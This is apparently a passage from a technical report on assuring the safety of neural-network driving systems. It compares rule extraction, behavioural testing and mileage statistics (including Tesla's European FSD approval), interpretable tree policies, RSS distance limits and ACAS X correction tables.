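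The extracted rules cover much less than this. Their inputs are the car's position, speed and direction of travel, and the positions of vehicles in front of it and within four metres, a distance a car travels in about 0.3 seconds at 50 km/h. Their only output is the desired speed, so they do not describe the steering. Beyene and Sahu left the camera image out of the rules, although they acknowledge that it contains more information.

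This omission can distort the rules. Suppose the network stops at a junction because the camera shows a red light. The rules have no input for the light, so the extraction can only connect the stop to something else, such as the car's coordinates. The result might be "if the car is between 118 and 121 metres along this road, the desired speed is zero". This rule could match most of the recorded drives and still give a reviewer the wrong reason for stopping. It would also stop the car when the light was green.

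The paper also leaves unclear which network the rules describe. Beyene and Sahu introduce the camera-based agent but write that a "privileged agent" drove in the experiment. In related work on CARLA, this term means an agent that receives the true state of the simulated world instead of camera images. If they meant this, leaving out the image would matter less for these rules, but the experiment would show little about networks that drive from images.

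To check the rules, Beyene and Sahu converted them into constrained Horn clauses. These are "if … then" statements that can contain unknown conditions, which a solver has to fill in. A simple safety problem needs three clauses, in which R stands for the unknown set of situations that the car can reach:

- If v is a starting situation, v is in R.
- If v is in R and one step of driving leads from v to v′, then v′ is in R.
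- If v is in R, v is safe.

If a solver finds a set R that satisfies all three clauses, the car can never leave the safe situations. An existing tool extracts the rules, a Java program written by the researchers translates them into clauses, and an existing solver searches for R. The extracted rules determine the second clause because they give the desired speed p for each situation, and the car's next position is its current position plus p times its direction of travel.

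The car cannot control other vehicles, so Beyene and Sahu treated the problem as a game between two players. The car chooses its speed, and its opponent moves the other vehicles by at most five units in each direction per step. This assumption is cautious because it includes movements that no sensible driver would make. It also lets the other vehicles jump sideways, which real cars cannot do.

The requirement was to avoid collisions. Beyene and Sahu define a situation as safe if

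angle ≥ 60° and not (angle ≤ 15° and distance ≤ p),

where the angle describes how directly two vehicles are heading towards each other. As printed, the part about distance has no effect. An angle of at least 60° can never also be 15° or less, so the formula reduces to "angle ≥ 60°". A vehicle one metre away at 70° then counts as safe, and one 100 metres away at 30° counts as unsafe. The word "and" after "60°" may be a misprint for "or". That would make the distance matter, but the condition about 60° would then have no effect. A reviewer could find this problem without knowing anything about neural networks, simply by checking what the formula means.

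The experiment covered four driving scenarios:

| Scenario | Rules | Conditions per rule, on average | Solver's result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 2,065 | 14.5 | unsat | 123 |
| One turn | 1,382 | 13.8 | sat | 574 |
| Full navigation with several turns | 12,414 | 20.5 | unsat | 730 |
| Full navigation with traffic | 5,661 | 17.4 | sat | 2,575 |

The run times are the most encouraging result. The longest run took 43 minutes, whereas Beyene and Sahu cite about 50,000 seconds, or 14 hours, for verifying one property of a network with just 300 units. Fewer rules did not always mean a shorter run. The largest rule set has 12,414 rules and about 254,000 conditions, but the scenario with traffic, which has fewer rules, took over three times as long.

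"Sat" (satisfiable) means that the solver found a solution, and "unsat" means that none exists. Beyene and Sahu do not state which result means safe. With clauses like the three above, a solution proves safety, so the rules would have passed for one turn and for traffic but failed for driving straight, which should be the easiest task. In the proofs by Bastani and colleagues, the solver searched for a failure instead, so "unsat" meant safe. If that convention applies here, all four verdicts are reversed.

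Even with this settled, the proof would cover only the rules. Beyene and Sahu report no fidelity for any scenario, so it is unknown how often the network would choose a different speed from the rules. If the car makes ten decisions per second, a fidelity of 99% would still mean one disagreement every ten seconds on average. Their work, which they call a first step, shows that a solver can process thousands of extracted driving rules in less than an hour, but it doesn't establish that the network drives safely.

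### Distilled trees in 2026

Recent work often uses the term "policy distillation" for training a simple policy to imitate a complex one. The experiments in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) address the gap between the tree and the network most directly. The task involved simulated drones rather than driving. Teams of three to seven drones moved on a 20-by-20 grid, exchanged messages, and tried to reach three targets without colliding.

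For five drones, the trees had an average fidelity of 97.9%, with about 1,800 conditions for each drone. Fidelity was 78.2% when the trees used only the drones' 14 raw observations, before the researchers added hand-designed features such as the distance to the nearest target. Using a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of specified events, they found a 0.3% risk of a collision during a mission, below the limit of 1%.

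Farooq and Iqbal then asked what this figure implies for the original networks. If the tree and the network disagree on a share ε of decisions and a mission has H steps, the network's collision probability is at most the tree's probability plus H · ε. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 420%. The researchers acknowledge that this bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 100%. The bound would stay within the 1% limit only if the tree disagreed with the network on no more than 35 decisions in a million, a fidelity of 99.9965%.

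They therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated missions and observed collisions in 0.2%, close to the tree's 0.3%. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps explain why the collision figures were so close. The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from these simulated missions, not from the proof about the trees. Farooq and Iqbal also estimate that errors in modelling the surrounding drones could add as much as 1.68 percentage points for a team of seven. That addition alone would exceed the limit, although they write that the total would remain well below it.

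An extracted tree can also score well on fidelity and task success but behave differently from the original network. The student project *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) extracted a tree from a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree was at most seven conditions deep and, like the network, kept the pole up in all 50 test runs. But the network varied its force smoothly, while the tree could choose from at most 128 fixed forces and switched rapidly between pushing left and right. In a car, steering or braking like this would be uncomfortable and would wear out parts, even if it never caused a collision.

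In the same project, Al-Tamari and Kadour kept the tree small by adding an input that combines the pole's angle and its speed of rotation. The right force depends on both together, but each condition in an ordinary tree compares only one quantity with a threshold. A similar input for braking would be the gap minus the amount it will shrink in the next two seconds. One condition on that number can replace many separate conditions on gap and speed.

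In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of fidelity to the network by using decision trees to explain a shield instead. The shield is software that blocks any action whose risk of violating a safety requirement is above a set threshold. Engineers calculate this risk from a model of the environment, so it does not depend on what the network has learned. They tested the method on standard reinforcement learning tasks, but their running example resembles driving.

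In that example, a moving agent is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. A first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. A second tree shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is below 5 metres. If the user asks why the agent may not keep its speed, the method shows what would follow: the agent would be at position 5 after the next step, and even braking from there would lead to a collision within two more steps. Splitting the explanation made the trees several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. A reviewer could learn from them which actions the shield permits and why, but not why the network selects one permitted action over another.

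## The case for approving on behaviour alone

Farooq and Iqbal had to rely on simulated missions to show that their drone networks were safe. Some people would judge automated vehicles the same way. They think a reviewer should measure how the vehicle drives and does not need to know why it drives that way.

### The comparison with a driving licence

A driving examiner decides whether to pass a candidate after watching them drive for less than an hour. The examiner does not ask what rules the candidate's brain uses to recognise a cyclist, and no neuroscientist could supply them. This works because reasoning can cause harm only through actions, which the examiner can observe. A vehicle's actions are even easier to observe because it can record its own speed, position and braking many times a second.

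Behavioural evidence also avoids several weaknesses of extraction. The tests run on the software that will drive the car, so nobody has to show that an extracted decision tree matches the network. They cover the whole vehicle in its surroundings, and could reveal the traffic jam behind a shuttle that stops for every cyclist. They work for both modular and end-to-end systems, so reviewers would not need new methods each time developers changed the design. If a vehicle crashes half as often as human drivers do, delaying its approval until reviewers have a readable explanation will also lead to avoidable deaths.

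The licence comparison has a flaw, however. A short test is enough for a person because examiners already know a great deal about people. They can assume that someone who stops for an adult on a zebra crossing will also stop for a child in a carnival costume away from one. Nobody could assume this about the detector that relied on white stripes. A network's faults also endanger more people than a bad human driver does, because every vehicle with the same software version shares them. A network therefore has to pass a much longer test, and the dispute is largely about whether a long enough test is possible.

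### Scenarios, simulation, audits and monitoring

No single kind of test is enough, so regulators combine several. In 2021 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe presented a framework for doing this, the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving.

Scenario tests start from a description of a road, the other road users and how they move, such as "a car in the next lane cuts in front". Testers then choose ranges for the quantities that matter, such as the gap between the cars, their difference in speed and the wetness of the road. With five quantities and ten values for each, this scenario has 100,000 versions, of which a test track can stage a few dozen.

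Simulation can run every version of a test scenario. Before relying on the results, testers have to repeat some versions on a track to check that the real vehicle behaves the same way. This check is especially important for networks that drive from camera images, because they may react to differences between rendered and real images that no person would notice. Tests in real traffic avoid this problem and include situations that nobody thought to simulate, but dangerous situations occur only as often as in ordinary driving.

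Audits examine the developer, for example how it chooses scenarios, who can stop a release, and what happens after a driver reports a fault. An authority cannot repeat all of a manufacturer's tests, so it needs audits to give it some reason to trust the results, although they are not strictly evidence about behaviour. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports incidents. Monitoring provides by far the largest sample, but people have already been exposed to any danger it reveals.

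### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research organisation RAND calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If fatal events are independent and occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn).

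Suppose a test fleet has had no fatalities. To say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human rate, it must have driven so far that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of the same clean record. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to complete the test if no deaths occurred. By the same formula, the test would have to cover about 435 million miles if one death occurred and about 578 million if two did. Even a successful test would show only that the vehicles were no worse than human drivers.

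Retraining can introduce new failures, so strictly speaking, the miles driven are evidence only for the software version that drove them. If each update reset the count to zero and a company released one every month, it would need 275,000 cars driving 1,000 miles each in that month. Those cars would have to be on public roads already, so the evidence could not arrive before approval. In practice, developers argue that most of the old evidence still applies. They can support this by repeating the scenario tests, replaying recorded drives in simulation, and giving the new version to a small share of vehicles first. How much of the old mileage should still count is a matter of judgement.

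It takes fewer miles to estimate the rate of a more frequent event. If a fleet drove about ten million miles without a serious collision, that would show that its rate is no more than 0.3 serious collisions per million miles. But collisions are an imperfect substitute for deaths, because a vehicle could have fewer collisions overall and still have more at high speed.

### Tesla's fleet record

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" has probably covered more distance than any other system that does most of the driving with a neural network. Customers have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of the evidence that the company gave to European regulators. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and city streets, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash record therefore reflects both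 the network and the driver. Driverless taxi fleets such as Waymo's have covered much less distance, but their crash records measure the software more directly because nobody at the wheel can correct it.

The following rates are major collisions per million miles in 2025, calculated from Tesla's counts. The manually driven cars are Teslas with automatic emergency braking and other active safety features.

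| Type of road | Supervised system, North America | Manual driving, North America | Manual driving, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Arterial road | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Urban collector road | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Local access road | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Within North America, the system has a clear advantage on every type of road. Across all roads, cars using the system had 2.5 times fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven cars. However, 63% of their miles were on highways, where collisions are rare, while the share for manual driving was 46%. With the same mix of roads for both groups, the factor falls to about two.

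It could fall further if other conditions were equal. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, which may affect when drivers switch the system on. If drivers prefer to take over in snow or at confusing junctions, the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. Tesla therefore describes its results as associations, not causal estimates.

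The comparison with Europe is less favourable. On highways, the American system and European drivers had practically the same collision rate. Weighted by the system's mix of roads, the system had only about 12% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas in Europe. Tesla regards this as good evidence because European driving is safer, so the system matched it under harder conditions. That may be right, but Tesla is then inferring how the system would perform on European roads from American data.

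Annual averages can also hide changes over time. On local roads, the system's rate of major collisions rose from 0.24 per million miles in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.16 in October. These rates come from only 4 and 15 collisions, and with so many roads and quarters to compare, a rise of this size could be chance. It could also be due to a software change, the season or a different group of users, and readers cannot tell which from the published table.

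The system covered 1.9 billion miles in 2025, about seven times the distance that Kalra and Paddock required. That could be enough to compare death rates, at least for the supervised system and if reviewers were willing to pool data across software versions. In its main findings, Tesla instead compares rates of major and minor collisions.

### What the approval rules require

The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, rely mainly on behaviour. Eriksson says they differ from older vehicle regulation in three ways. They limit approval to an operational design domain, they test the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how particular components work, and they extend testing on public roads into the period after approval. Eriksson argues that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how the vehicle will behave, and that the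 public become subjects in an experiment because authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the vehicle goes on sale.

*EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), an online guide, says a manufacturer's file should include the operational design domain, the safety concept, validation in scenarios, the handling of software updates and monitoring in use. None of these requires anyone to explain what a network has learned. The European Commission's requirement to describe the effect of each input variable comes closest, but a manufacturer could try to meet it with a description based on tests instead of extracted rules.

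The United Nations rules that governments agreed in 2026 set a similar standard. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, a report in the German trade magazine Autohaus, summarises it as "at least as safe as a human" and describes the demands on driving skill as modest. NHTSA's draft of the related global regulation requires a safety case, but this can rest on test results, crash statistics and audits. The European and United Nations rules therefore do not appear to require an explanation of a network's internal logic, but both allow one, and an assessor who finds the other evidence too weak could ask for it.

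### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's supervised system has been the most prominent test of behavioural evidence in 2026. Regulation 2022/1426 does not apply to it because the driver remains responsible. It falls instead under the driver assistance rules in UN Regulation No. 171, which it does not fully meet. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's general law on vehicle approval, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe.

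Tesla told regulators that its system is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because the network learns to imitate good human driving and chooses its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization". It asked for five exemptions, which would, among other things, let the car start manoeuvres by itself without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, and in some cases exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. Instead of complying with the rules, the company offered statistics and test drives.

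The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD Supervised an approval for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 RDW test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. Tesla's evidence included 793,000 miles that its engineers had driven in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. Tesla also recorded 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and roundabouts in six European cities, and reported a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events.

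The absence of collisions in the engineers' drives can show that a system is not grossly dangerous, but not that it is as safe as a person. At the rates in the table, ordinary drivers in manual Teslas would have had roughly an 80% chance of covering the same distance without a major collision. The engineers' 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) are 0.4% of the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

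Tesla had too few collisions to count, so it used more common events as substitutes, including emergency braking, rapid acceleration, hard cornering, and use of the horn and indicators. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the method for a Reuters investigation, republished by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They considered honking and indicator use poor signs of crash danger and hard braking a better one, though its relation to crash rates is not well established. They also objected that Tesla had compared its own professional drivers with ordinary owners, and all seven concluded that Tesla's study did not show that the system prevents fatal crashes.

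Outsiders could not check RDW's conclusion. The agency declined to publish its test results or explain how it had evaluated them, citing its duty to protect manufacturers' information, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, saw no reason for this secrecy. RDW also weakened its claim, from calling the system safer than other driver assistance systems in April to calling it "at least as safe" in June.

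The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, sent the agency nine questions in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for evidence of a benefit beyond that of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems already compulsory in the EU. It also asked about two American investigations, one into the system's failure to obey traffic laws, such as by running red lights, and the other into whether it warns drivers when camera visibility is poor. ETSC's letter to transport ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), added that drivers tend to pay less attention as a system appears more capable, and that this effect may take months of ordinary use to develop. The group also objected that Europe has no independent body like the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate crashes. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function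 breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject two speed-related functions.

RDW answered some of these points. It said the European and American versions of the software are not comparable, which makes both the American investigations and Tesla's American mileage less relevant to its approval. The agency increased mandatory reporting from once a year to once a month. In June it reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", but it did not define a relevant incident, so this figure is hard to compare with a crash rate. RDW answered the charge that it had worked too closely with Tesla by saying that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of assessment and does not compromise its independence.

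Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that some of Tesla's statistics compared crashes severe enough to set off airbags with a national rate that included much milder ones. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment, but elsewhere it defends comparisons within its own fleet as the most direct method, because the same equipment records both groups. RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics.

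On 1 September, Tesla published its collection of evidence and new results from the five European countries where drivers could then use the system. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* gives the collision counts, and EVWire gives the distances. Cars using the system had 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres, while manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,296 million, a rate 4.1 times as high. This is much better evidence than the engineers' drives because it comes from ordinary owners on European roads. But with only 12 collisions, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.4 to 8, and the pooled figure does not adjust for any difference in the roads driven.

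By early December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval. Member state representatives may vote on 15 December on EU-wide approval, which needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the population. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission still considers further technical changes necessary, and that the national approvals will lapse after six months if the vote fails. Tesla has already renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It now lets drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

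The changes reported so far concern the system's name, its speed and its supervision of the driver. Regulators found the problems behind these changes by watching the car and reading about its functions. None of ETSC's nine questions is about how the driving network reaches its decisions. This supports the behavioural view, because even the system's critics mainly want better measurements and public access to them.

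Testers cannot answer every question by counting. ETSC says that Dutch drivers have filmed the car crossing solid lane lines. The network may have failed to detect the line, or it may have learned too broad an exception for passing obstacles. Testers can distinguish between these explanations by varying the scene, but only if they have thought of both. If a new version stops crossing the line in the filmed places, they still have to find out whether the update removed the cause or only corrected the behaviour in those places.

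### Failures too rare to sample

The main objection to approval on behaviour alone is that a test can miss rare failures. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error in one of every 100,000 encounters with a traffic light, roundabout or similar feature. It would have a 10% chance of completing 230,000 encounters, the number in Tesla's city tests, without an error. If 40,000 cars each had 20 such encounters a day, they would make eight dangerous errors daily, and safety would depend on the drivers.

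More driving reduces this problem but does not remove it. A network might have 1,000 different faults, each of which causes a failure once in a billion miles. Together they would cause one failure per million miles. A test of 275 million miles would produce about 275 failures, enough to measure the total rate quite accurately. But it would reveal only about 240 of the faults, most of them through a single incident. Even if engineers repaired all of these without introducing new ones, about three quarters of the faults would remain.

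Supporters of the behavioural view can reply that total risk is what matters for approval. Faults that have not appeared in hundreds of millions of miles can add only a limited amount to that risk, however many there are, and human drivers also make rare and inexplicable mistakes. Developers can use simulation to test rare situations much more often than they occur in traffic. Once monitoring reveals a fault, an update can correct it in every vehicle, whereas drivers learn very little from one another's mistakes. Rule extraction also relies on sampling, since engineers usually measure the fidelity of the rules on a sample of inputs.

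This reply is convincing as long as future conditions resemble those in the test. The overall rate applies to a particular mix of roads, weather and people, and a rare fault can become common when the mix changes, as in the invented case of the pedestrian detector that moved from the city centre to a residential district. A low average can also hide a high risk for a small group. Separate results for each district or group would show both problems, but only if testers know which divisions matter.

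Approval on behaviour alone also leaves open who bears the risk while monitoring continues. A fault that first appears on the road may injure someone before engineers can correct it, and Eriksson's description of the public as experimental subjects applies to pedestrians who never chose to use the system. Runtime limits on the planner could prevent some of these injuries even if nobody has found the fault in advance. Unlike crash counts, a true extracted rule could reveal a whole class of failures before the first one happens, as the rule about white stripes would.

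## The case for readable, bounded or provable designs

Testing and rule extraction both begin with a trained network that nobody can read. Some researchers would rather build driving functions that people can read, limit what an unreadable function can make the car do, or prove properties of the network before it controls a car.

### Rudin's argument against explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known statement of this view. Rudin treats an explanation as a second model, such as a surrogate tree, that imitates most of the network's behaviour. Such explanations "must be wrong" somewhere, because one that matched the network on every input could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a reader who cannot tell which cases those are has little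 reason to trust it in any particular one.

Higher agreement does not solve the problem, because a surrogate can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so the simple model may have used race as a stand-in for them. In the same way, a rule about street lamps could fit the outputs of a detector that responds only to the zebra crossings beside them.

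Many engineers accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate than readable ones. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Florida. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the proposal more strictly, requiring anyone who deploys an opaque model to prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. That would be very hard to do, since failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. As a milder alternative, Rudin suggests making organisations report how well readable models did on the same task.

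Rudin's argument that explanations "must be wrong" counts only against extraction that describes the whole network with a surrogate that is simpler because it leaves something out. An explanation can be exact, since the rules for the small braking network matched it on all eight inputs, although Rudin could fairly answer that the rules should then control the braking instead of the network. A single rule can also be true without describing the whole network, as with the activation patterns that Prophecy proves.

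Driving also differs from Rudin's main examples, which come from criminal justice, medicine and energy supply. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and suggests building some readability into vision models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* goes further, saying that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. By the same argument, a readable pedestrian detector would be a bad choice if it missed more people than an opaque one. Rudin's case is stronger for planning, where the inputs can be gaps, speeds and other named quantities.

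### Trees trained to drive

If a readable planner can drive as well as a network, there is no need to extract rules from the network. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), including engineers from Ford, tested this in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. They used Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, a type of decision tree trained by reinforcement learning.

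The usual way of training a network does not work on an ordinary decision tree because it relies on small changes in a weight causing small changes in the output, and a yes-or-no condition either flips or stays the same. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by training trees with soft conditions, which consider all the inputs together and follow both branches with different probabilities. They then converted the soft tree into an ordinary one, which could make it perform far worse. On a lane-keeping task, one soft tree's average reward fell from 465 to −43,526 after conversion.

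Paleja and colleagues make the conversion part of every training step, so the tree they train is the same one that controls the car. To choose an action, the tree keeps only the input with the largest weight in each condition and follows one branch. For example, a condition with a weight of 2 on the gap, a weight of 1 on the speed and a threshold of 1 becomes "2 × gap > 1", or "gap > 0.5". To update the weights, the algorithm calculates as if the conditions were still soft.

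Each end point of the tree contains a short formula, such as "acceleration = 0.3 × gap − 0.5 × closing speed", instead of a fixed action. The tree stays small because it doesn't need a separate branch for every level of acceleration. VIPER's much larger tree for the running robot had no such formulas.

The table gives average rewards in four simulated driving tasks. In the three tasks on closed tracks, the car has to keep the traffic around it flowing smoothly. The directly trained trees use two inputs in each formula.

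| Task | Directly trained tree | Tree extracted with DAgger | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 458.5 | 395.2 | 478.2 |
| Ring road, one lane | 121.9 | 121.5 | 121.7 |
| Ring road, several lanes | 1,280.4 | 1,249.4 | 1,011.9 |
| Figure-eight track | 1,088.6 | 1,113.8 | 1,104.3 |

These trees have between 125 and 205 parameters, compared with 69,000 to 83,000 for the largest networks, so the results support Rudin's view that readable models can compete when the inputs are meaningful. Paleja and colleagues report a 33% advantage over networks on the multi-lane ring road, but this is relative to the average of three networks, the smallest of which did very badly. The tree was only about 3% ahead of the best network, which earned 1,239.5.

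They also simulated a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, where the car had to join from one ramp and leave by another. A tree with four end points and 49 parameters completed ten test drives without a collision, hard braking or an unsafe lane change. The largest network, with 71,426 parameters, had one collision, two cases of hard braking and three unsafe lane changes. The simulator prevents real collisions, so the researchers counted any braking above 10 m/s² as a collision. But a network with 862 parameters also avoided all three problems, and another tree with four end points made 30 unsafe lane changes. That tree was unsafe despite being readable, although a reviewer could inspect it to look for the cause.

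A reviewer can also check such a tree completely. The conditions on each path define a range for every input, and the formula at the end of the path is linear, so the formula's highest and lowest values are easy to calculate. Software could use these values to confirm that the car never accelerates hard when someone is within five metres. The checking time grows only in proportion to the number of conditions times the number of inputs.

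In one study, 34 participants calculated the models' outputs by hand. They were faster and more accurate with a tree than with a neural network, and they rated the tree as easier to interpret. A written paragraph containing the same rules worked about as well as the diagram. This confirms that people can follow the trees, but the study did not test whether they would notice a dangerous rule, which is a reviewer's job. *No silver bullet* adds that the reasons people read off a tree can contain many unnecessary conditions, like the extra condition in the braking tree. Software can remove these quickly, so even a readable model benefits from computed explanations.

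The main weakness is that the trees receive the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles. On a real road these would come from a perception network, which would still be opaque. *Patronus* (November 2026), a driving system that combines neural and symbolic components, has the same limitation. It reads the scene directly from the simulator, so its planner's input includes even a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The paper therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on what the planner could achieve with real sensors.

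In the table, the tree extracted from the largest network earned more on the figure-eight track than any directly trained tree, and a tree extracted without DAgger did best on the single-lane ring, with 123.2. Training a network first may therefore still be a good way to find a readable policy, although direct training was clearly better on the other two tasks. These extracted trees replace the network, so they need not describe it accurately.

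### Limits on a planner nobody reads

Engineers who cannot read a planner can still check what it tells the car to do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules for this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and automated driving technology. They considered it impractical to prove safety by mileage, because they estimated that it would take 30 billion miles to demonstrate their target of one fatality per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers.

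RSS turns five common-sense principles into mathematics: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The principle about the car in front becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts. The rear car needs a gap of at least

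d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the next is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

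For illustration, let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 ≈ 29.4 metres.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the car has half a second to react and must then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The paper also translated the model into executable code in a way that preserves the proof.

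The proof does not depend on how the planner works. A monitor could apply the limit to a tree, a network or an end-to-end model. Engineers would not have to repeat the proof when they retrained the network, whereas evidence from mileage weakens with every update.

The minimum gap is reliable only if its assumptions about other drivers hold. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres sooner, and the rear car may hit it. Assuming harder braking makes the rule safer but increases the gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the minimum gap would be 54.4 metres, and the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. They aim for a car that never causes a collision, but they don't promise that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded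 by others cannot stop them from hitting it.

RSS also requires the positions of other vehicles. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses a real traffic scene in which the perception system missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. A monitor cannot enforce a distance to a vehicle that perception has not reported. To reduce this risk, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing subsystems for every object, validated separately from the planner.

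Someone who favours extraction could accept such a limit and still want to see the rules, because the monitor prevents some collisions but does not explain why the planner came close to causing them. Extracted rules might show that the planner keeps a proper distance on dry roads but depends on the monitor in rain, when the assumed braking of 5 m/s² may not be achievable.

### A table of the network's mistakes

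In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) limited an aviation network in another way, by correcting every mistake it makes. They worked with simplified versions of ACAS X, the collision avoidance family that includes ACAS Xu. ACAS X gets its advice from a table that needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have only 512 MB. Neural networks can compress the table, but they get some entries wrong.

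The team ran its networks on every entry and saved each mistake, with the correct advice, in a smaller table called a Safety Net. In flight, the system searches this table first and uses the networks only if it finds no match. For turning advice, 40 networks with three hidden layers of 100 units each reproduced 99.65% of about 2.2 million entries. The networks and their corrections took up less than 5 MiB. For advice on climbing and descending, nine networks with five such layers reproduced 97.77% of about 36 million entries. The complete system took up 223 MiB, almost all of it corrections.

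The combined system gives the correct advice for every entry in the original table, without anyone having to understand the networks. However, the guarantee covers only those entries. Real distances and angles usually lie between them, and the system rounds to the nearest entry, whereas the original method interpolates. The turning system also assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a full ACAS Xu system would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with 53,792 for each turning network in their study.

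A Safety Net also requires a complete table of correct answers. Such a table is feasible for the gearbox controller that Bosch engineers helped to develop, which has three numerical inputs, but not for a pedestrian detector, which has far too many possible inputs and no complete specification.

Where the inputs are few enough, the same idea could help with extraction. Engineers could run the rules and the network on every entry and list the disagreements. At those points, the rules and the list together would describe the network exactly, which would meet Rudin's objection. But if the list ran to hundreds of thousands of disagreements, it would again be too long for a reviewer to read.

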